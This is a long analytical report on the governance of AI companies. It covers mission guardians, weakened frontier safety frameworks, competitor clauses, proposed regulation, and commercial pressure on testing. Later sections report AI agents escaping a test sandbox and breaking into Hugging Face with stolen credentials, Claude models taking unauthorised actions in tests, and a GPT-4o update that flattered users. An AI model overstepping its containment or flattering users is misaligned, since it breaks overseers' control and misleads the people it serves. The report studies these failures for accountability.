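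The directors also failed to end sales in Israel and the territories it controls, which they had said were inconsistent with the mission. In 2022, Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream there permanently. Three years later, Unilever spun off its ice-cream business, so the directors can no longer impose costs on it.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023. The dismissal of Altman nearly destroyed the company, and several of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's 2025 restructuring did little to reduce the risk of another such crisis. They consider Anthropic safer because its trustees know that stockholders can remove them. They expect any future company with a guardian to copy the kill switch.

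Fan and Nguyen, who study the corporate structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, also attribute OpenAI's board conflict and the later departure of safety staff to the company's combination of a nonprofit and a business.

Fried and Reiter show that a guardian can fail badly, but they give little evidence of how often this happens. They identify only three companies whose guardians could override investors, and the directors of Ben & Jerry's worked with Unilever for two decades before the dispute. The dispute probably doesn't explain the whole fall in Unilever's value, because a company that large gains and loses billions for many reasons.

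The cause of the failures is also open to dispute. Unilever was eventually able to overrule the Ben & Jerry's directors, and OpenAI's staff overruled its board. Both sets of guardians could start a conflict but lacked the power to win it. Stronger guardians might have achieved their aims, and more skilful ones might have explained themselves better or chosen a smaller conflict. It is unclear whether OpenAI's directors acted for the sake of safety.

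A good guardian would sometimes accept a loss to the company to spare society a larger one, as in the invented example of the extra month of testing, so harm to investors is not always a sign of failure. Giving investors a kill switch would discourage such decisions as well as reckless ones.

### Can a mission guardian do too little?

*Amoral Drift*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, argues that profit pressure will eventually defeat corporate structures such as those at OpenAI and Anthropic. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had used the phrase to describe a problem with takeovers. Suppose a careful company's shares are worth $100 each, and a buyer who plans to cut safety spending offers $110. A shareholder with 100 shares gains $1,000 by selling, and so few shares will almost certainly not decide whether the takeover succeeds. Even shareholders who would prefer the company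 to stay careful may therefore sell.

For now, a buyer could not take control of Anthropic by acquiring all its Class A shares. The buyer would have less than half of the ordinary votes, and the trust would still choose most of the board. But guardians of a company's mission, such as the trust, can be pressured in other ways. Fried and Reiter summarise the usual criticism that guardians have no personal incentive to pursue the mission, while founders, investors and employees paid in shares all push them towards profit.

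Weiss stresses the influence of staff and investors who have no formal control. Anthropic cannot remove this influence by changing its charter. Google and Amazon, for instance, hold Class N shares, which carry no votes, but both companies still supply computing power that Anthropic needs. Employees can leave if a long delay makes their shares less valuable or their work less interesting.

Each founder owns shares worth more than $19 billion at the offer price, so delaying a model could cost any of them a great deal of money. But they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion and makes their personal interest smaller than it looks. A founder who wants to fund charities still has a reason to want a high share price.

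The strongest evidence against the pessimists is that the safety committee of OpenAI's foundation has twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Anthropic's trust has a much shorter record, since its appointees became a majority only in April 2026. Two months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. The company's refusal to allow some military uses of Claude shows that it will sometimes accept a commercial loss on principle, but its leaders made that decision without being forced to by the trust.

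Anthropic is also under less immediate financial pressure than OpenAI was in 2023. It has large cash reserves and could survive a delay of several months without asking investors for money. A longer delay would be harder because the company would still have to pay for computing.

### Founders without a guardian

The founders of Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX could also spend heavily on safety over shareholders' objections, but if they don't, no trust or foundation can replace the companies' directors.

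Shareholders sometimes want more safety. Activist investors at Meta tried for years to raise concerns about children's safety at its annual meetings, and the company resisted. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns, according to The Straits Times. Zuckerberg's voting power had protected him from these investors, whose warnings turned out to be worth heeding even on financial grounds alone.

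Anthropic's public shareholders would be just as easy to outvote if they asked for more caution. The difference is that Anthropic's founders have to persuade each other, and the trustees can replace directors who ignore a danger. The Straits Times contrasts the seven founders' shared power with Elon Musk's sole power at SpaceX. But the seven have worked closely together since before they founded Anthropic, so they may disagree less often than seven independent people would.

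## Have safety commitments weakened as competition grew?

Companies write their own safety frameworks and can change them. Twelve developers published frameworks after a government summit in Seoul in May 2024. Several have since revised theirs, and most changes to existing promises have weakened them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic now let their rivals' conduct affect how strict their own safeguards must be. Theory predicts that companies will weaken their commitments when they race, but these companies had other reasons to rewrite their early promises too.

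### How much do the frameworks promise?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the twelve documents for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They adapted their 65 criteria from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Companies earn points for steps such as defining how much risk they will accept and having auditors check their decisions.

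Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for costly steps like pausing development, and often left unclear who could make or veto the decision.

These low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation had decades to develop its practices. But a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could close much of the gap without solving new technical problems. Stelling and colleagues scored only what the documents promise, and a company may do more or less than that.

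*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on that commitment. However, the scores count only what companies have made public, and companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements private.

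The Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 *AI Safety Index* graded companies on their conduct as well as their documents. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, and Google DeepMind received a C. The other five companies, including Meta and xAI, received a D or D−.

### What changed between versions

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of the same frameworks, commitment by commitment, whereas a score describes a framework at one moment. Only seven of the twelve developers had published more than one version: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the South Korean company Naver. Zhu traced 12 of their revisions.

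A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly it binds the company, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" counted, for example, but rewording a sentence without changing its force did not.

The older versions contained 536 commitments, counting a commitment again each time its company revised the document. Of these, 230 (about 43%) became weaker, including those that disappeared or moved to another document. Another 76 (about 14%) became stronger, and the rest kept their force.

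Companies also added 173 commitments, a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If every addition counts as a strengthening, 249 changes strengthened the frameworks and 230 weakened them. This count favors the companies, because adding a promise to publish a report doesn't make up for dropping a promise to stop.

Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own change log or announcement would learn of each change. Eight of the revisions came with a change log or announcement, and those eight contained 392 material changes. Companies clearly announced 36% of these changes, mentioned 34% only vaguely, and left out 30%.

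Some of the unreported changes were important. OpenAI's 2023 framework had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. In 2025 OpenAI left outside testing to its own discretion, without mentioning this in its 12-item change log. xAI weakened its promise of outside testing of its safeguards, and it published no account of any of its four revisions.

Companies also clearly announced 48% of the changes that strengthened a commitment, but 30% of those that weakened one. For example, Google DeepMind had set a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, such as by doubling its pace. It removed the figure and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Companies failed to mention 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings, so the difference is mainly in how vaguely they described the weakenings. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent.

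A Claude model did the first pass of coding, Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, and other runs of Claude checked the results. No second person coded the documents independently, which is a weakness. The models agreed closely on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction, but less well on whether the company had clearly announced the change, so the finding about weakened commitments is more reliable than the finding about changes that weren't clearly announced.

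Zhu's figures show little sign that commitments weakened faster as competition grew. In revisions before January 2026, 78% of changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 72% afterwards. Even if the share is steady, standards keep falling with each revision, and 12 revisions are too few to reveal a trend. What the companies wrote is the best evidence about competition.

### Do mission guardians make a difference?

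One of the two companies with a mission guardian came first in each of the three rankings. Two companies are too few to separate the effect of a guardian from everything else they have in common. Both began with an unusual concern about AI risk, which could explain both why they set up a guardian and why they scored well. Google DeepMind has no guardian and did only slightly worse in the *AI Safety Index*.

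The timing also makes it less likely that Anthropic's trust explains the company's rankings, because the trust's appointees became a majority of the board only after all three rankings had appeared.

In Zhu's data, however, 89% of the changes to existing commitments at Anthropic and OpenAI weakened them, compared with 62% at the other five companies. This may be because their early promises were stricter, which left more room to weaken them. Even so, having a guardian did not prevent the weakening. Anthropic's board approves changes to the company's framework after consulting the trust, which cannot veto them.

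### Three clauses about competitors

A competitor clause lets a developer relax or assess its safeguards based on what rivals have released. Three leading developers have one, though the clauses work differently.

| Developer and date | Before | After | Did it announce the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It could release only models whose risk was medium or lower once safeguards were in place. | It may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. | Yes, in its change log |
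| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The framework had no provision on rivals' risk. | Its decisions on release may consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models. | Not clearly |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It would not train or release a dangerous model without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. | It promises to delay for adequate safeguards only if it has a clear lead or if all its competitors have strong safety measures. | Yes, at length |

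OpenAI said in April 2025 that before making an adjustment under its clause, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Google DeepMind's provision relies on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. If a rival already sells a model that gives the same help with making a weapon, keeping a second one off the market prevents little harm. This reasoning is sound for one company but can fail across an industry, because five companies could each correctly conclude that their own model adds little while the total risk stays unacceptably high. Stelling and colleagues warn that judging risk against competitors could gradually weaken standards across the industry.

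Anthropic made the largest change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets out measures the whole industry should take to keep risks low, but says Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including those against helping people make biological weapons, and promised to maintain them whatever others do.

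Anthropic's original 2023 safety policy was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. Williams and Freund point this out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which compares the policy's versions for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. In the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic widened the clause to cover any rival that was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI adopted its own clause six months later, so Anthropic may have set the example, though the order of events is the only evidence for this.

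The important change in 2026 was to Anthropic's default safeguards. Williams and Freund explain that the company used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. It now starts with weaker ones and promises to raise them only if rivals do the same or if it is clearly ahead. The policy therefore no longer requires strong safeguards when nobody knows who is ahead or how careful the other companies are.

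### Would pausing alone make things worse?

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while the others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

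This argument works only if rivals are close enough to overtake Anthropic and less careful than it is, and if Anthropic reduces risk more by staying at the front than by stopping. When Anthropic published the new policy, it acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The *AI Safety Index* gives little reason to expect that OpenAI would be a much more careless leader, since it gave both companies the same grade. The argument is more persuasive if a company graded D is likely to take the lead.

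Anthropic does have some evidence that it has influenced others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on the idea. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in that practice. He accepts that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

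Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore draws others into two races at once, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even the best current safety practices badly inadequate.

According to Williams and Freund, a pause would also have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have pushed governments to act. A report that finds the risk unacceptable but defends the release anyway would attract much less attention. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own promises without adopting its new reports.

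Anthropic has since slowed down several times without waiting for its rivals:

- It held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that this probably cost much of a lead of several months, according to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post.
- It stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks after Claude models took unauthorised actions in security tests, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports.
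- In November it put off training its next model by at least six weeks, to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

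A leading company can therefore wait for weeks or months, at least when it has plenty of cash. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the November announcement, but this is poor evidence that investors reward caution, because index funds had to buy the stock the same day, as techtrenches.dev notes. Anthropic had also disclosed a training delay of more than a month in its October prospectus and had released two new models three weeks before the announcement, so investors could see little harm to the company from the delay.

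None of these delays shows what would happen in the hardest case, an open-ended pause during which rivals overtake the company. But they do weaken the claim that a company must either keep pace or lose all influence. For example, Anthropic could have promised to wait for up to three months without risking its place at the front for long.

### Were the early promises badly designed?

Anthropic gives another explanation for the change. The 2023 policy required stricter safeguards if a model reached certain capabilities. Anthropic (2026) says that this requirement pushed it to build better safeguards, but that the capability thresholds were much harder to apply than it expected.

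Biology is its main example. Claude models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue that the risk is low, but the tests are too limited to show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, which was also inconclusive. More powerful models become available before such studies end.

The strictest safeguards may also have been impossible to implement. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which found that no one can yet protect model weights against the most capable state attackers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

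These are good reasons to rewrite the thresholds, but they don't fully explain why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. If a company promises to stop until it has a certain safeguard, and nobody can build that safeguard, it has to stop for a long time. That makes the promise unworkable only if the company is unwilling to stop, and the main reason Anthropic gives for being unwilling is that others would continue. The design problem behind this change, the most important one, is therefore largely a result of competition.

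New laws may also have weakened commitments. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Microsoft said it had changed how often it reviews its framework to match regulatory obligations, but it did not say that it had gone from reviewing every six months to every 12. But the California law cannot explain OpenAI's clause, which appeared months before the state passed the law.

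Anthropic does not give revenue as a reason for the change, though it acknowledges in the policy that safety work can conflict with "competitive and commercial priorities." The documents contain much more direct evidence for rivalry as a cause than for pressure from investors. The two are hard to separate, because a company that falls behind its rivals also loses customers and funding.

Critics disagree about how much blame Anthropic deserves. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises that others had relied on, and so made future agreements between labs and governments harder. He still thinks Anthropic was right to say so openly, since it was not going to keep them. Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the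 company would not have kept. But they note that many people had believed the promise was binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them.

### What did Anthropic change afterwards?

Anthropic replaced the old promise with a public list of safety goals, called a roadmap, and a risk report every three to six months. The reports must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks, and they cover some models that it uses only internally. Anthropic writes the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports, so outsiders mostly have to trust the company.

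One provision gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust a veto. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals already create, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. But the board could later remove this requirement, and would only have to consult the trust first.

Later versions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) clarified that the company might still pause in situations its competitor commitments did not cover, and redefined the threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic described the changes as mostly clarifications, but Zhu counted four weakened commitments and one new one.

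Later that month, in version 3.2, Anthropic let the trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. By version 3.4, in July, it had written that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. It had also narrowed access to the full reports. In February it had promised unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. Under Anthropic's July *Responsible Scaling Policy*, at least 200 employees are to receive them, and other staff with regular clearance are to receive a version with minimal redactions.

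Anthropic has met some of its voluntary goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards almost three months early. This is modest evidence that a non-binding goal can change behaviour, though this was a research goal and did not require Anthropic to give up sales.

Anthropic's stronger wording on pausing and the delays of 2026 suggest that it is still willing to pause, even though it dropped the promise. But outsiders can no longer predict when it will do so, and nobody outside the company saw the training schedule that it says it delayed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that ad hoc decisions were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

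### From promises to laws

If no company can stop alone without losing ground to its competitors, the obvious remedy is a rule that applies to all of them. Williams and Freund wrote in early 2026 that Anthropic was not pushing for such rules as hard as its own argument implied it should, but the company has pushed harder since.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders signed it.

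Amodei followed in September with an essay proposing three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with nearly the same access as employees. Democratic governments and the industry would jointly govern the pace of development. The United States would seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its limits on chip exports. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk supported the call.

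A draft law that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October, was more cautious. It would have let the government block a model only if it persuaded a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would have overridden some state rules. Safety campaigners called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called imprecise.

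Amodei took a tougher position in his November essay, arguing that any federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. He proposed five elements for the law: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on AI that improves itself, and government power over the pace of development. The limit on self-improvement would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one.

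Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself, while Amodei wants at least 60 days for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the 14-day period could get longer. Alignment and security work are exempt, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. The gap between the two periods is roughly what the collective action argument predicts, since a company will accept a longer delay if its rivals must accept it too.

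Amodei still opposes a general pause. He argues that it is infeasible, that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and that the benefits are too great to give up. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a promise to stop alone, but he doesn't say how to tell when that condition is met, so nobody could show that Anthropic had broken the promise.

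These proposals have not satisfied the company's critics. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause, and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. The proposed waiting period would only partly address this complaint, because it would slow self-improvement but not end it.

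David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the opposite complaint, calling the November plan regulatory capture, which happens when companies shape rules to serve themselves at the public's expense. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company with Anthropic's cash reserves can afford audits and evaluators more easily than a start-up can, and a waiting period for everyone could help today's leaders stay ahead.

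But the plan would also be hard on Anthropic. It would give outsiders access to its work, let the government block its training runs, and leave it open to lawsuits even when it had obeyed the rules. In its policy, Anthropic also asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. A company that wanted only to keep out competitors would probably ask for protection from lawsuits and from stricter state laws, which Amodei now rejects. The leaked draft fits the charge of capture better than the November essay does, so the text that Anthropic eventually supports in Congress will be better evidence than either.

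### Which companies back rules that would bind them?

Among the leading developers, Anthropic has made the most detailed public case for rules that would restrict its own work. In 2025, it opposed an attempt to stop states from regulating AI without a federal law to replace their rules. It has also accepted embedded evaluators before any law requires them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish a policy on the pace of development by that date.

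Statements of support from the other companies are harder to interpret. Altman, Hassabis and Musk gave up nothing by supporting a general call to slow down, and a company can support regulation in principle while opposing every specific bill. The EU's code of practice for advanced models, which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, has been a clearer test. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

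This record only partly matches the companies' structures. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have bodies meant to protect their missions, signed the code, but so did Google and Microsoft, which have no such bodies. All of them also had a reason to cooperate because they sell in Europe, where the underlying law applied whether or not they signed.

The United States has relied mainly on voluntary promises. In September 2026 the White House announced an accord, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX later agreed under it to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Meta's participation suggests that it objects more to binding rules than to safety measures. The accord is voluntary, like the 2023 commitments, on which companies scored little more than 50% on average.

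## Does the need for money change testing, staffing and products?

Weak promises matter less if companies are careful anyway, but the evidence of what they do varies in quality. OpenAI has admitted some mistakes, and internal memos and court filings show managers' reasoning in a few other cases. However, much of what outsiders know about testing and staffing comes from unnamed employees, who may have grievances or see only part of the company. Some criticism relies only on timing, for example that a company changed a safety team shortly before a planned share sale.

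Most of the known cases involve OpenAI. It runs a chatbot with more than a billion users, and dozens of its current and former employees have spoken to journalists, so the number of cases doesn't show that it is less careful than its rivals.

### Shorter tests

In spring 2024, OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o, the model that would power ChatGPT. Some safety staff felt pressured to rush their tests for catastrophic risks to meet that date, according to three unnamed people in a Washington Post article carried by the Sun Journal. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before testing began, and the testers completed the work in one week.

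OpenAI confirmed the tight schedule but denied cutting corners. A representative of the testing team said a week had been enough, because the team had rehearsed beforehand and had evaluators ready in several cities. Managers had also agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. But he called the timing "squeezed" and said the team had decided not to work that way again. There is good evidence that the launch date shortened the tests, but little evidence that this made the model less safe. The reason for the date is also uncertain. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that rivalry played a part, but this is only an inference from the timing.

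Testers had just days to examine OpenAI's o3, whereas GPT-4, a less capable model, had gone through six months of tests, according to a Financial Times report described in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Its sources said that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources, and that OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. METR, an outside organisation, also wrote that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time.

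OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process faster. That is reasonable, because a company that releases many models can reuse tests it built for earlier ones. Automation would not explain why testing became less thorough, but the evidence that it did comes mainly from anonymous sources.

Companies have also released models without a published safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August. These dates are public, but they are weak evidence of the companies' motives, and a missing report doesn't mean that the company skipped the tests. Google was not short of money, so if commercial pressure explains its delay, the pressure probably came more from rivals than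 from investors.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In the most serious testing failures of 2026, models escaped from their test environments. OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI agents had left a supposedly isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged in a November complaint that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

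According to the Los Angeles Times, Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that the company ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

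CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring, according to PBS.

No court has ruled on the allegations. If proved, they would show that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate and that the company misled the public about them. Bonta blames a culture that puts growth first, but a nonprofit lab could make the same mistake through carelessness. Proving his explanation would take further evidence, such as messages in which managers rejected a safer test environment because it was slow or expensive.

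Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from those practices. He also wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two named defendants, the company and its foundation, would together owe $400,000, which OpenAI earns in a few minutes. The court could count far more violations, but the ordered changes and the loss of profits are the remedies that could change the company's incentives.

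### OpenAI's safety teams

Safety research competes with products for computing power, because the same chips can train or run a model that customers pay for. In July 2023, OpenAI created its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI far more intelligent than people. It promised this research 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years.

Kahn (2024) interviewed six people familiar with the team for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. All six said the team never received anything close to 20% of OpenAI's computing power. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips. Tech Brew reports that The New Yorker later put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

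One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI could have delivered most of the computing power in later years, but it dissolved the team after ten months.

The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just resigned. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. His account is stronger evidence than most because he gave his name and had direct knowledge, and five of Kahn's sources supported it. They said the shortages got worse after Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, so internal politics may also have contributed. Another source said the problems had begun earlier.

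OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike publicly and described a different approach to safety, with more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on future ones. Researchers can reasonably disagree about this approach, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI broke a specific public promise.

OpenAI also required departing employees to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said in May 2024 that he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. The risk of losing shares helps explain why so many accounts from this period are anonymous.

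In the *OpenAI Report Card*, campaigners list four safety teams that they say OpenAI has dissolved: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. OpenAI dissolved Mission Alignment in February 2026 (Çıtak, 2026, *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*). It disputes that it dissolved Preparedness, which assesses catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded that team at the end of July 2026 as part of streamlining before its stock-market listing.

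OpenAI denied this. It told Engadget that research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety (*OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, 2026). Engadget corrected its article. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web updated *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Both sides agree that the team's leader moved to another job and that different senior staff now handle different dangers. They disagree largely about whether that still amounts to a team.

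The report card also says that OpenAI dissolved Preparedness "right before" the Hugging Face break-in. According to the newspaper, the change came afterwards, so it could not have contributed to the break-in.

Moving safety specialists into other teams can improve safety, because engineers may ignore warnings from a separate group, while a specialist who works beside them can influence a model early. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, considered this possibility when OpenAI moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research group, but accepted that critics had good reason for doubt. The specialists may also end up reporting to managers who have launch dates to meet. A reorganisation before a listing is therefore weak evidence of lower safety unless someone can show that less safety work got done or that managers ignored more warnings. There is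 such evidence in the Superalignment case, where witnesses described specific requests that managers refused, but not so far in the Preparedness case.

### Why researchers resigned

Several researchers have left OpenAI with complaints like Leike's. William Saunders, who resigned in February 2024, said he had seen a pattern of rushed safety work "in service of meeting the shipping date".

Anthropic had largely avoided such departures until September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, and wrote that Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

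Coxon's evidence about Anthropic's conduct is more limited than the headlines suggest. He had worked there for only four months. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually skip steps in overseeing its models. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the safety work inadequate to the pressure on it but did not call it fake.

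He gave up money by leaving, because his first Anthropic shares would have vested two months later. He still owned OpenAI shares, but he criticised both companies.

Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with parts of his post. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI companies keep building because of commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors. Current employees rarely name commercial pressure as a cause. But Marks was explaining why companies build such systems at all, and he did not say that Anthropic had skipped a test or ignored a warning.

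Resignation letters are also a biased sample, because contented employees seldom publish their reasons for staying.

### How ChatGPT became a flatterer

The best evidence on products comes from an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI explained the failure in detail, and journalists later interviewed many of the people involved.

OpenAI refines a model by giving it prompts, scoring its responses and adjusting it to favor responses that score well. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For the April update, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this and other changes had probably weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery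 in check.

An invented example shows how a modest increase in the weight of users' ratings can change which answer training favours. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users rate them at 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up 30% of the total score, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.71 to 0.69. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68, and further training pushes the model towards flattery.

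The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Despite the testers' doubts, OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response, and later admitted that this "was the wrong call."

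Once released, the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the launch.

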